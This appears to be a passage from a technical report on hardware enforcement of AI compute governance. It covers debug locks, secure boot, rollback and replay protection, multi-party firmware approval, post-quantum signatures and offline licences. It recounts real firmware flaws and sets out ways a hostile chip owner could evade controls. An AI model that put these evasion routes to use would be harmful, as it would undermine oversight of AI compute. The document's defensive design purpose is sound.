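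Authenticated unlocking lets the manufacturer investigate a device, but anyone who steals the signing key can unlock every device that accepts it. OpenTitan uses a separate token for each chip, which limits the damage if one token leaks, but not if the manufacturer's whole list does. In an agreement between rival states, a government could also order a manufacturer on its territory to hand over the signing key.

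Both designs erase the secrets first in some form, which stops a thief from forging the device's attestations but does not keep the accelerator under control. An owner who unlocked 10,000 secure processors could still load them with firmware that approved everything. If each accelerator were cryptographically paired with its secure processor, erasing the secrets would also stop the accelerator, so a stolen key could be used for sabotage but not to evade the rules.

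Permanently closing debugging access looks like the better default for a secure processor whose owner may be hostile. The manufacturer could keep some of its diagnostic ability by leaving perhaps 100 devices in a returnable state at a site that all parties monitor, and trying to reproduce on them any faults that owners report.

### Two failures at Intel

The best-known failure of a debugging lock involves the Intel Management Engine, which controls a computer's hardware and networking independently of the operating system. Taking over the engine therefore gives an attacker control of the computer. In November 2017, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies announced that they had full debugging access to the engine through a USB port, according to The Register's *Intel's management engine* (2017).

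The underlying cause was a common programming mistake. Positive Technologies' *PT-2017-12* (2017) describes buffer overflows in the engine's firmware, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it and overwrites whatever comes next. In *Inside Intel Management Engine*, Goryachy and Ermolov explain that the flaw let them run unsigned code, which could turn on debugging for the engine's own processor core. The lock on the debugging port therefore depended on the firmware being secure. A secure processor should have hardware that keeps the port closed whatever code is running.

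The same flaw affected a very large number of machines. Rapid7's *INTEL-SA-00086 vulnerabilities?* (2017) lists Intel's sixth, seventh and eighth processor generations among those affected, along with firmware for servers. Positive Technologies told Intel about the flaw on 26 July, and Intel released a fix on 20 November, 117 days later. If a malicious owner were the first to find a similar flaw in a secure processor, they would have at least as long to exploit it.

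The other failure came from weak settings rather than a programming mistake. Firmware Security's *INTEL-SA-00127* reproduces Intel's warning that restrictions in the start-up settings of several Xeon server processors were too weak, potentially allowing someone with limited physical access to reach the platform's secrets through the debugging interface. So a sound locking mechanism is not enough if the manufacturer ships the chip with the wrong settings.

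### Small code and few commands

Once the debugging ports are closed, an attacker will look for ordinary flaws like the one in the Management Engine. Rohlf (2024), in an essay sceptical of using hardware to enforce AI rules, argues that a memory flaw shared by every device would make the rules easy to evade. Rohlf expects governments to extract and study the firmware, however well the manufacturer disguises it, and warns that fixes are hard to deliver to devices in an adversary's possession.

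The simplest defence is to write less code. If programmers left one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines (an invented rate), a secure processor with 20,000 lines of firmware would have two flaws, while one with a million lines would have 100. Reviewers can also read 20,000 lines several times. These are strong reasons to leave out convenient features such as remote administration. The Management Engine had such a feature, and in May 2017 researchers found that it accepted an empty password.

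Keeping the list of commands short matters as much as keeping the code short, as the IBM 4758 shows. This card protected encryption keys, cost around $4,000 and was used mainly by banks. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* reports that no known physical attack could reach the keys inside its tamper-resistant casing. IBM's banking software for the card also required two or more people to combine their permissions for any sensitive operation.

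*Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond extracted keys without touching the casing. With limited permissions and no accomplice, they collected the data in one ten-minute session, then worked out the keys on their own equipment. They exploited a flaw in the command set. Each command worked as documented, but certain combinations let a user use weak keys to obtain strong ones. Bond's *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* describes the principles behind such flaws and gives design rules for avoiding them.

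Finextra's *students crack bank security systems* reports that a US government agency had validated the physical security of the banks' devices but not their software. A certificate for a secure processor could also exclude software, so a buyer should check what it covers.

A secure processor could easily have the same kind of flaw. Suppose it has one command that backs up its stored data before maintenance and another that restores the backup afterwards. Each is reasonable alone, but together they let an owner reset the running total of training computation to an earlier value. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of commands. Ten commands allow 1,000 sequences of three, whereas 100 commands allow a million. A designer can therefore check a small set of commands far more thoroughly.

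### What NVIDIA proved about its firmware

Memory-safe programming languages rule out most buffer overflows and similar mistakes. SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada, also supports formal verification, in which software tools prove mathematically that a program has certain properties for every possible input, not just the ones tested.

AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* describes how NVIDIA adopted the SPARK programming language. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so its account is likely to be favourable, though much of it is named NVIDIA engineers describing their own work. In a trial in late 2018, a small team converted nearly all the code of two programs from C to SPARK in three months. One was a root of trust for code running on several other security processors. NVIDIA has since used SPARK for start-up code, checks on the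 GPU's firmware and parts of a kernel that isolates programs from one another.

For most of this code, the engineers aimed to prove that no run-time errors could occur, such as writing outside a reserved area of memory or producing a number too large to store. James Xu, a manager at NVIDIA, estimates that about 70% of common publicly catalogued vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. The engineers also proved that some critical parts of the code do what their specification requires. One engineer who compared new SPARK modules with their C equivalents found no difference in speed.

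These two kinds of proof give very different assurance. Suppose a function should accept a licence only before its expiry date, but the programmer has written the comparison the wrong way round. The function never misuses memory, so it can be proved free of run-time errors even though it accepts only expired licences. To catch the mistake, the programmer must also write a contract, a precise statement of what the function should do. The contract should be that the function accepts a licence *if and only if* it is unexpired, because a function that rejects every licence would satisfy a contract with *only if*. People still have to decide whether the contract is right, since the tools can prove only that the code matches it.

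Public evidence supports the claim that NVIDIA has formally verified selected modules of the security logic on the small processors inside its GPUs, and proved full correctness for only some of them. Petrie and Aarne make the broader claim that this logic "appears to be formally verified". AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) notes that when SPARK programs call code written in other languages, engineers must test the results because the tools cannot prove them.

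A proof also depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (AdaCore, 2021) reports that two hackers tried to break NVIDIA's SPARK firmware and instead found a weakness in RISC-V, the open instruction set that the processor used. Falvo (2021), in *when the ISA is the weakest link*, disputes this description and blames NVIDIA's reading of the RISC-V specification. The weakness involved a register with no defined value at start-up, and Falvo argues that it would have been harmless if NVIDIA had switched off interrupts at reset, as the specification requires. In either case, the proof did not cover the weakness. Proofs of this kind also do not cover fault injection, such as voltage glitches.

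### AI-driven flaw-finding

In 2026, AI agents can search code for flaws far faster and more cheaply than human specialists. The earlier comparison between attacking firmware and opening enclosures assumed that specialists would spend $20 million to find one firmware flaw. If AI reduced that cost to $200,000, attacking 10,000 devices would cost $300,000, or $30 per device, compared with about $5,000 to open each enclosure. Keeping the firmware secret would also offer less protection, because an attacker could have agents analyse a copy taken from a device.

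Verifiers can use the same agents, and can do so first. If the designers publish the code before manufacture, every party to an agreement can search it for flaws and the designers can fix them. The permanent boot code should get the most scrutiny, since nobody can change it after manufacture. AI can also write the formal proofs that used to take scarce experts months. A proof-checking program accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so the parties do not need to trust the AI.

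This probably helps the verifiers more than the attackers if the program is small, open and rarely changed, because such a program starts with few flaws and repeated searches should remove most of them. A large closed program gives attackers the advantage, because they need only one flaw that the manufacturer has missed, and nobody else has been able to examine the code properly.

In either case, a credible claim would say that particular teams, using particular tools and a stated budget, had found no unfixed exploitable flaws in the processor by a certain date. Nobody can state once and for all that it has none. A verifier can measure how good the search was by planting known flaws in a copy of the code. If the agents find 45 of 50 planted flaws, they probably miss at least a tenth of real ones, which may be harder to spot. The verifier should repeat the search whenever much stronger AI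 models become available, and the authority needs a way to retire firmware that fails it.

### Evidence to demand

A buyer or regulator should ask the supplier of a secure processor for the following:

- **Debugging and test access:** a list of every port and test mode, with results from an outside team that tried to use each one on finished chips in their production state.
- **Shipped settings:** the exact build options and fuse values. For example, OpenTitan's published code includes an optional temporary way to unlock blank chips, and a buyer should know whether the supplier has included it.
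- **Erasure:** a demonstration that an unlocked or returned chip cannot reveal or recreate its earlier keys, even through scan chains.
- **Unlock keys:** the names of those who hold them, the number of devices each key opens and the plan for a theft. If the supplier says that unlocking is impossible, the buyer needs proof that the hardware rules it out.
- **The accelerator's response:** a test showing that the accelerator stops when its secure processor leaves the production state.
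- **Test coverage:** a record of which lines of the design the tests have exercised. OpenTitan publishes such a record, line by line, for the circuit that controls its life-cycle states.
- **Size and commands:** the number of lines of code, a complete list of commands and an analysis of what an owner could do by combining them.
- **Proofs:** the modules and properties they cover, their assumptions about the hardware, any unproved code that the modules call, and files that let an outsider rerun the proofs.
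- **Flaw searches:** the date, tools, budget and detection rate of the latest search, and every flaw that remains unfixed.
- **Repair times:** how long the supplier took to fix past flaws, and which parts of the code it cannot change after manufacture.

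## Verifying firmware, approving updates and preventing rollback

Even if the debugging ports are closed, an owner can still try to start the secure processor with different code. The monitoring program has to be stored in rewritable memory so that the authorities can update it, but anyone who holds the device can usually rewrite that memory too. The processor must therefore check whether the code is genuine and current each time it starts.

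### From permanent code to the monitoring program

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* sets out how an OpenTitan chip starts. The first code to run is in read-only memory (ROM), and nobody can change it after manufacture. At this point the hardware lets only the ROM code run and treats everything else in memory as data. The ROM code then takes these steps:

1. It reads the header of the next program, which gives the program's location, its signatures and the public keys that go with them.
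2. It looks for the same public keys among those the manufacturer stored in one-time programmable memory. If none matches, or the key is not valid for the chip's life-cycle state, the chip does not start.
3. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the program, together with any limits that the signer chose, such as the identity of a single device.
4. It checks the signatures against that hash. A chip without protection against voltage glitches can sometimes skip this step.
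5. It marks the program's memory as executable and jumps to it.

The second program, which the manufacturer can update, checks the third in the same way but with different keys. The third can then check the monitoring program. The chip also mixes a hash of each program into its attestation keys, so modified firmware gets different keys and an auditor can see the change.

The whole chain depends on the comparison in step 2, because anyone can generate a key pair and sign a program with it. A signature is evidence only if the chip already holds something to compare the key with. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes a more compact way to store that reference. Some quantum-resistant public keys are 2,592 bytes long, so storing just one would take more than 20,000 fuses. Caliptra's fuses hold only a 384-bit hash that covers a list of the manufacturer's keys. The firmware package supplies the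 list and the key, and the ROM code checks both against the fuses.

Caliptra also saves time by checking signatures only on a short header. The header contains the firmware's version number and the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each program. If someone changes one byte of a program, the program's hash no longer matches the table. If they update the table to match, the table's hash no longer matches the header, and they cannot change the header without a new signature.

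Both designs need changes to suit AI governance. They divide the signing keys between the chip's manufacturer and its owner, and in OpenTitan the owner signs everything after the second program. An accelerator's owner could therefore sign their own monitoring program. The authorities would have to hold the "owner" keys instead, and the device would have to reject the command that transfers it to a new owner.

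Even then, OpenTitan's manufacturer alone signs the second program, which checks all the later ones. A government that could compel the manufacturer to sign a version that skips this check would no longer need anyone else's approval. Caliptra's ROM code is better suited to parties that distrust each other because it requires both the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures on the same header. Its attestation also records whether the hash of the owner's keys came from fuses, and an auditor should require that it did.

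### A signature check that accepted forgeries

In 2024, Google researchers found that many AMD processors would accept forged microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. These chips had a built-in signature check. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that each update carried a public key and a signature. The processor hashed the key and compared the result with a 128-bit value AMD had burned into the chip.

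The weakness was that AMD had used CMAC, a message authentication code, as the hash. Such a code lets two parties who share a secret key check that nobody else has altered their messages. Someone who knows the key can construct a different message with the same code, because CMAC was not designed to prevent this. Every AMD processor had to contain the key to carry out the check, so anyone who extracted it from one chip could use it against all the others.

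Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes Google's finding that AMD's key was a worked example from a US government standard, so nobody needed to extract it, and that AMD reused it from its first Zen generation until at least the fourth. Google's researchers could use the key to make new public keys that matched AMD's stored value, and microcode that matched a genuine signature. Pagani (2025), in *Binarly Tracking Updates for CVE-2024-56161*, reports that their demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

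According to AMD, an attacker needs administrator access to the machine, and could then read or alter the work of customers whom AMD's trusted execution environment is meant to protect. That attacker might be a dishonest employee in cloud computing, but would be the machine's owner in AI governance.

The repair was slow because it had to go through many companies. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024 and announced it on 3 February 2025. Ten days after the announcement, Pagani had seen fixes from only four computer manufacturers. AMD added its fifth Zen generation to the affected products in April. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) notes that updating the operating system is not enough, because a complete fix needs new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer. AMD's customers can ask for an attestation that shows whether a machine has the fix, which is a good model for a secure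 processor.

AMD's processor would have rejected a genuine update with one byte changed, so a tester who tried this might have wrongly concluded that the check worked. A specification should therefore name the hash and signature algorithms, and the evaluator should confirm that the published ROM code uses them.

The length of the hash also matters when several parties approve the firmware, because whoever drafts an update could search for two versions with the same hash, submit the harmless one for approval and install the other. Even with a sound algorithm, finding such a pair would take only about 2⁶⁴ attempts for a 128-bit hash, which a large computing cluster could manage. For SHA-256, it would take about 2¹²⁸, which is far out of reach.

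### Old firmware with a valid signature

An owner who cannot forge a signature can still try to reinstall an older, flawed version of the firmware. Rollback protection usually keeps the lowest acceptable version number in fuses. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so the number cannot be stored in ordinary binary, where going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean clearing two bits. Designers count burned fuses instead, so four burned fuses mean a minimum version of 4. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends keeping three copies of each fuse and counting it as burned if any copy reads 1, so that a power cut halfway through an increase cannot lower the number.

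These counters have a limited number of steps. A counter with 64 steps lasts five years and four months if the authorities retire one version a month, and about 15 months if they retire one a week. It would fill in under 11 hours if every rule change in Davidad's ten-minute cycle used a fuse. Caliptra sets aside 128 fuses for its main firmware, and Microchip describes a part with 255, which would last about 21 years at one a month. A full counter still blocks the versions it already excludes, but the authorities can't use it to retire any more.

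Authorities can make the fuses last by burning one only when an old version has a flaw serious enough to justify blocking it. Caliptra keeps the current firmware version separate from the minimum version allowed, so a release can be version 10 and leave the minimum at 7. Rules that change often should have their own version number in rewritable memory inside the secure processor, so that the fuses are used only for the firmware that reads those rules.

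Some chips cancel signing keys instead of versions. Intel (2020) describes a programmable chip in which burning a fuse invalidates everything signed with a particular key. This is the right response to a stolen key, but a clumsy way to retire one version, because every other program signed with that key must be signed again.

Caliptra adds a second protection for stored secrets by giving each firmware version its own encryption key. The chip derives the key for version 7 by applying a one-way function to the key for version 8. Version 8 can therefore read what version 7 stored, but an owner who manages to run version 7 again cannot use it to read what version 8 stored under its own key.

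Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off version checking and is intended only for development and manufacturing. Its attestations include the state of this fuse, so an auditor can reject any device whose fuse is burned. An evaluator should also try to load retired firmware onto a finished device by every available route, including recovery mode and writing directly to the memory chip.

Rollback protection doesn't make an owner install a new version. Aarne and Petrie point out that it can even give states a reason to delay, because a state could wait until its rivals had irreversibly installed stricter rules and then be the only one able to break them. The proposed remedy is expiring licences, which depend on a trustworthy clock.

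### Replaying the processor's own records

The secure processor must also authenticate its own records, which change constantly, whereas firmware comes from outside and changes occasionally. If the processor stores the running total of training computation in an ordinary memory chip, along with a message authentication code computed with an internal key, an owner might lower the total by restoring an earlier copy of both.

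The restored record is genuine and its authentication code is valid. Encryption would not prevent this attack, known as a replay, because the owner can copy the record without reading it. Firmware rollback protection would not help either, because the firmware is up to date. Fuses cannot prevent replays because the total changes far too often for fuses to record each change.

The standard solution is a monotonic counter, a counter inside the chip that can go up but never down. If the counter stands at 5,000, the processor saves a new total like this:

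1. It writes the total and the number 5,001 to a spare part of the memory, leaving record 5,000 in place.
2. It advances the counter to 5,001.
3. It releases the results that the new total accounts for.

When the processor restarts, it accepts only the record whose number matches the counter, so it rejects an old copy numbered 1,200. If the processor loses power after step 1, record 5,000 still matches, and the work missing from it never left the device. The accelerator has to restart at the same time, or its memory could keep the uncounted results after the restart.

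The processor must also treat a missing record as a failure. If it started a new total whenever it found no valid record, an owner could reset the total by erasing the memory.

Frequent saving can wear out the counter. If its memory cells tolerated 100,000 writes, a counter that advanced every second would wear them out in about 28 hours. Designers can spread the writes over many cells, or count work in advance. For example, an accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The processor could add that amount to the saved total at the start of the hour and save nothing more until the accelerator had done that much work. After a power cut, the total could be too high by at most 0.36% of a 10²¹ FLOP limit, but never too low, so the owner could not gain extra computation from the error.

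A hash tree is the usual protection for the months of logs in ordinary memory. The processor divides the logs into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash remains. It keeps that final hash in its secure memory. Any altered, missing or outdated block changes the final hash.

With the tree, changing one block in a terabyte of logs requires recomputing only about 28 hashes, even though the logs contain about 250 million 4-kilobyte blocks. The same structure can protect working memory on a separate chip, but checking it on every access is slow, so it is better for a small secure processor to keep its working memory on its own chip.

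An evaluator can test rollback protection on a finished device by copying every external memory, running a workload, restoring the copies and checking whether the device refuses to continue.

### Approval by several parties

Petrie and Aarne express the approval rule for updates as *k* of *n*, meaning that at least *k* of the *n* named parties must sign. They also suggest varying *k* with the type of update. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures.

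Their pseudocode hashes the firmware, skips unknown and repeated signers, counts the valid signatures and accepts the update once the count reaches *k*. It never looks at the version. Firmware that five of seven parties approved two years ago still has five valid signatures, so it would pass. Petrie and Aarne list rollback protection as a requirement elsewhere and presumably expected a separate test to handle it, but an engineer who copied the algorithm as printed would leave the hole open. A corrected version could look like this:

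```
may_run(header, image, signatures, device):
    if header.product != device.product:         return NO
    if SHA256(image) != header.image_hash:       return NO
    if header.version < device.minimum_version:  return NO
    if header.new_minimum > header.version:      return NO

    approving_keys = empty set
    for each (key, signature) in signatures:
        if key is in device.approver_keys
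           and signature is valid for key and SHA256(header):
            add key to approving_keys

    if size of approving_keys < device.k:        return NO
    return YES

after the new firmware has started and passed its self-tests:
    device.minimum_version =
        max(device.minimum_version, header.new_minimum)
```

The parties now sign a header that contains both the version number and the hash of the firmware. If the signature did not cover the version number, an owner could put a new number on an old program. The device must read its own values, such as the minimum version and the list of approvers, from memory that the owner cannot change. The corrected logic also counts distinct keys, whereas the original counts distinct names and would count one key twice if it appeared under two names.

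The device should run this test at installation and at every start, because an owner might write old firmware directly to the memory chip. Any update that changes the list of approvers or the value of *k* should need at least as many signatures as a full firmware update. Otherwise, the smaller group that can adjust settings could give itself control over firmware approval.

The choice of *k* is a balance between forgery and paralysis. Suppose there are seven parties, and each key has an independent 5% chance of theft. Under a 5-of-7 rule, a thief needs at least five keys:

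P(forgery) = 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006

If each key instead has an independent 5% chance of being lost, updates stop once three are gone, because only four signers remain. The chance of that is about 0.4%. Other thresholds give these results:

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge an update | Chance that lost keys block all updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 190 in a million | 0.02% |
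| 5 of 7 | 6 in a million | 0.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.1 in a million | 4.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0008 in a million | 30% |

The forgery figures are too low if the keys share a weakness. If all seven parties kept their keys in the same model of device, and that model had a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed the keys, the chance of forgery would be at least 1%, more than a thousand times the figure for 5 of 7. The parties should therefore use different hardware from different suppliers. They can also reduce the risk of loss by keeping backup keys, although each backup could itself be stolen.

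Lost keys can block an update, and so can parties that refuse to sign. Blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, or three under 5-of-7. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) The two expect each major state to demand enough votes to block changes on its own, because the others could otherwise agree on rules that slowed only that state's chips. They therefore prefer to require every member of a small group of approvers to sign new rules. A smaller number, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules, so that one member could not shut down everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign.

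The power to grant extensions could also keep old firmware in use. If three blocs agreed on stricter rules, two of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for use in a hidden data centre. Rollback protection would not help, because the devices there would never have installed the new version and would have no record of it. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's signing key inside a secure device that numbers its signatures in sequence and will not sign two conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to further research. Attestations would also expose the old version, but only on devices that inspectors know about.

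### A permanent fallback that nobody can repair

Owners have reason to fear a system that lets the authorities tighten the rules indefinitely. Petrie and colleagues discuss a baseline ruleset that a device would fall back on when its licence or current rules expired, and compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline might always allow small clusters with slow outside connections, and might also allow workloads that the authorities had once signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

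This protection conflicts with rollback protection. The authorities must be able to retire any firmware found to have a security flaw, but a fallback they can retire guarantees nothing. Suppose the fallback allows clusters of up to 64 accelerators and someone later finds a way to join clusters. The owner of 10,000 accelerators could let the current rules expire and train on all of them under the fallback, and improving the main firmware would not prevent this. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could fix such a flaw without the owners' cooperation.

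Permanently approving a particular model has a similar problem, because people may discover how dangerous it is only after years of use. It is also hard to decide how restrictive the fallback should be. Petrie and Aarne suggest slowing the accelerator rather than stopping it, but 10,000 accelerators at 5% of normal speed still do as much work as 500 at full speed.

Designers could let the approvers repair the fallback by unanimous vote. But with seven parties and the 5% loss rate above, lost keys would have a 30% chance of making this impossible, and a unanimous group could still abuse the power. Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to make all updates voluntary, but owners would then have no reason to install a fix that closed a useful loophole.

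The choice of signers could also protect owners. If a licence from any one of several rival governments were enough to keep a device running, an owner would need only one government's support, and every piece of code would remain replaceable. But a government could then keep its own companies' devices running even after the others had objected.

Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be too difficult for early devices. That seems right for any ruleset that must recognise approved models, since this needs a lot of code. If the parties insist on a permanent fallback, the least risky kind would be fixed circuitry that switches off the accelerator's fast connections and limits its speed. It would be too simple to contain many flaws, and the parties could check it thoroughly before manufacture. If owners mainly want assurance that nobody will ever force a device to report its location or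 contact an authority, Petrie and colleagues favour leaving out forced updates and using the device only to verify claims.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Most devices today check RSA or ECDSA signatures, which are at risk from quantum computers. The code that checks the first signature is in ROM and can't be updated, so a chip that supports only these algorithms will depend on them for as long as it is in use.

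In 2020, the US standards institute NIST approved LMS, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, for uses such as firmware signing. In August 2024, it published the standard for ML-DSA, a more general quantum-resistant scheme. CNSA 2.0, the National Security Agency's list of algorithms for US national-security systems, allows firmware to be signed with LMS or ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA. It set a 2030 deadline for those systems to use only quantum-resistant firmware signatures. NIST's November 2024 draft plan would end approval of RSA and ECDSA signatures after 2035. The agencies can revise these dates, so a contract should refer to the versions in force when the parties sign it.

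LMS rests on well-understood hash functions, but it requires great care from the signer. An LMS key is a large set of one-time signing keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge a signature. A signing computer restored from a backup could reuse a key, so signers need their own replay protection. The number of signatures is also limited. Caliptra's version allows 32,768, which is ample for monthly firmware updates but would last only about 227 days if signers approved a rule change every ten minutes.

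ML-DSA has no such limit and seems the better choice when several governments each have to manage a key. Its signatures are 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the ECDSA signatures that Caliptra uses. Five approvals would take about 23 kilobytes, which hardly matters for an occasional update.

The open designs have moved quickly to adopt post-quantum signatures. OpenTitan now requires both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA-87 signature on the second program, although a setting in one-time memory can turn the ML-DSA check off. Caliptra had a fuse that allowed ECDSA alone until CHIPS Alliance removed it in version 2.0. Its firmware now needs an ECDSA signature and either an LMS or an ML-DSA one. CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes the ML-DSA-87 support as compliant with CNSA 2.0, and Microsoft reports that version 2.1 includes protection against side channels. Requiring both kinds of signature guards against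 an undiscovered weakness in the newer algorithms.

Adoption in finished products is harder to judge. CHIPS Alliance (2024) lists Google, Microsoft and AMD as committed to putting Caliptra in their server chips, but a chip with an early version of Caliptra, or with the wrong settings, could still accept ECDSA alone. A buyer can test for this by loading firmware with a valid ECDSA signature and a corrupted ML-DSA signature onto a finished device. The device should not start the firmware.

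### Recovering from a faulty update

A damaged update is easy to handle because its signature check fails. Caliptra then keeps running its existing firmware, and OpenTitan stores two copies of its second program so that it can start from one if the other fails the check.

An update that all the parties have signed can still contain a bug that crashes the processor. The device should install the update in a spare slot, start it on trial, and raise the minimum version only after the new firmware passes its self-tests. If the new firmware crashes before then, the device can return to the previous version. OpenTitan supports such a trial for its third program by letting the current firmware choose a slot for the next start only.

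An owner could exploit this safety margin to keep flawed firmware by cutting the power during every trial, which would make a good update appear to fail. The device should therefore count the trials with a monotonic counter, stop the accelerator after a small number of failures, perhaps three, and wait for new firmware or an inspector. CHIPS Alliance notes that someone with physical access can easily disable any update or recovery mechanism, wherever designers put it, but the owner would gain nothing by doing so if the accelerator stopped.

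The authorities can find many faults by updating a few devices first. If an update permanently disables one device in 200, or 50 out of 10,000, a trial on 100 devices has only a 39% chance of revealing the problem, while a trial on 600 has a 95% chance. The test devices should be in different data centres, since some faults appear only with particular accelerators or cooling systems.

If both copies of the firmware fail, the ROM code needs a way to load a replacement over a cable. This recovery route has to apply the same signature and version checks as a normal start, or an owner could use it to install old firmware.

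A mistaken increase in the minimum version is worse, because nobody can reverse a burned fuse. The only repair is a new release with a version number at least as high as the new minimum. Under 5-of-7 signing, five parties would have to examine and sign that release while the affected accelerators stood idle, so they should rehearse an emergency signing.

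## Keeping trustworthy time

Expiring licences work only if the secure processor can tell when they have run out. The owner controls the building, the power supply and usually the network, and would gain if the clock ran slow.

The word "clock" covers three different needs, and a specification should say which of them it means.

| Need | Question the device must answer | Rules that depend on it | Hardware |
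|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Is it past 31 March? | Licences that end on a date; waiting periods for outside data | Clock with backup power, set from a trusted source |
| Elapsed time, including time without power | Have 90 days passed since the last licence? | Compulsory renewal at fixed intervals | Counter with backup power |
| Short intervals | Did the reply take less than 10 milliseconds? | Location checks; brief delays on incoming data | Ordinary oscillator that runs while the device is on |

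A device can count training computation without a clock, but it needs one to close a loophole in a cap on that computation. A developer could save a model's weights at the end of one run, reload them as ordinary outside data and start the count again from zero. Petrie and Aarne propose a waiting period for data that no auditor has inspected. An auditor's statement or a public blockchain would show that the data's hash existed at least three months earlier, which the device can check only if it knows the date. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits, or 30 months.) They think a delay of seconds might be enough to stop developers from secretly combining simultaneous runs, and a simple timer could impose that.

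### Licences for machines without a connection

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal scheme called offline licensing. Each licence is a small signed file containing one chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second.

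The chip handles licences as follows:

1. After secure boot, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner cannot replace it without breaking the manufacturer's signature.
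3. It records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses all computation until it gets it.

The owner of an isolated data centre can get licences by sending the chips' identifiers to the regulator by email or through a website, then carrying the signed files in. The flexHEG variant adds a minimum firmware version to each licence. If new licences require version 9, an owner still running version 8 has to update before using them.

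An abrupt halt could be expensive, because in a training run that links 10,000 accelerators, one accelerator's expired licence might hold up all the others. Petrie suggests storing several licences on the chip to prevent needless interruptions. Arm recommends that a watchdog timer, which restarts a system when an important task overruns, should give a warning first so that software can save its work, and a licence meter should do the same.

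Petrie designed the scheme for existing chips, and it relies on three features: firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 accelerator describes the first two. Petrie infers that the H100 also has secure non-volatile memory, because rollback protection must store the minimum firmware version number securely. He does not know how much of that memory is free.

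The amount matters because a chip without securely rewritable memory may have to burn a fuse for each licence. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of fuses might be available. Such a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it is switched off, so every restart uses up a new licence. With 100 spare fuses and one restart a week, the chip would run out in under two years, however long each licence lasted. A secure processor with a monotonic counter could save the remaining allowance across restarts. A chip with no suitable memory at all could send the regulator a fresh random request at each start, but then nobody could restart it without waiting for a reply.

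In 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust version of the firmware might take six months to write and that chips could support it within a year. It would remain open to physical attack, for example on the wires that carry the meter's signal or on the circuit that halts the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes to counter this kind of weakness by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

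### How long a licence should last

Short licences let new rules take effect sooner, but they make every accelerator depend on a constant supply of signatures. The table is for 100,000 chips whose licences expire at evenly spread times and are not renewed early.

| Licence length | Longest time an owner can ignore a new rule | Licences needed per day | Chips stopped by a three-day failure at the signing office |
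|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | About 1,100 | 3% |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 3,300 | 10% |
| 7 days | 7 days | About 14,300 | 43% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 100,000 | All |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 14.4 million | All |

Computers can easily sign 14.4 million licences a day, or 167 a second. Protecting the signing key is harder. A regulator that signs once a quarter can keep its key offline in a safe, but one that signs every ten minutes has to keep the key in a machine that runs day and night. If several governments must sign each licence, all of them have to do this. Signing a single dated message that covers all devices except those it lists would cut the number of signatures to 144 a day, but the keys would still be needed every ten minutes.

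Issuing licences early protects owners from failures at the signing office, but it lengthens the time they can ignore a new rule. If the regulator issues each 90-day licence ten days before the previous one ends, an owner who has just received one can ignore a new rule for 100 days. An owner who has stockpiled licences, with a new 90-day one in use and two more in reserve, could carry on for 270 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators should ask for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. Fixed dates are a simpler remedy, because a licence for January to March expires at the end of March whether or not anyone has used it.

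Petrie and colleagues want the renewal interval to be adjustable, so that the authorities can shorten or lengthen it as circumstances change. A 30-day licence issued five days early seems a reasonable starting point. It would limit the delay to 35 days and let the signing office fail for up to five days without stopping anyone's work. The authorities could switch to shorter licences in a crisis, but an owner could use up the current licence first, so the authorities would have to act at least a month before they needed the faster response.

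### Calendar time or hours of use

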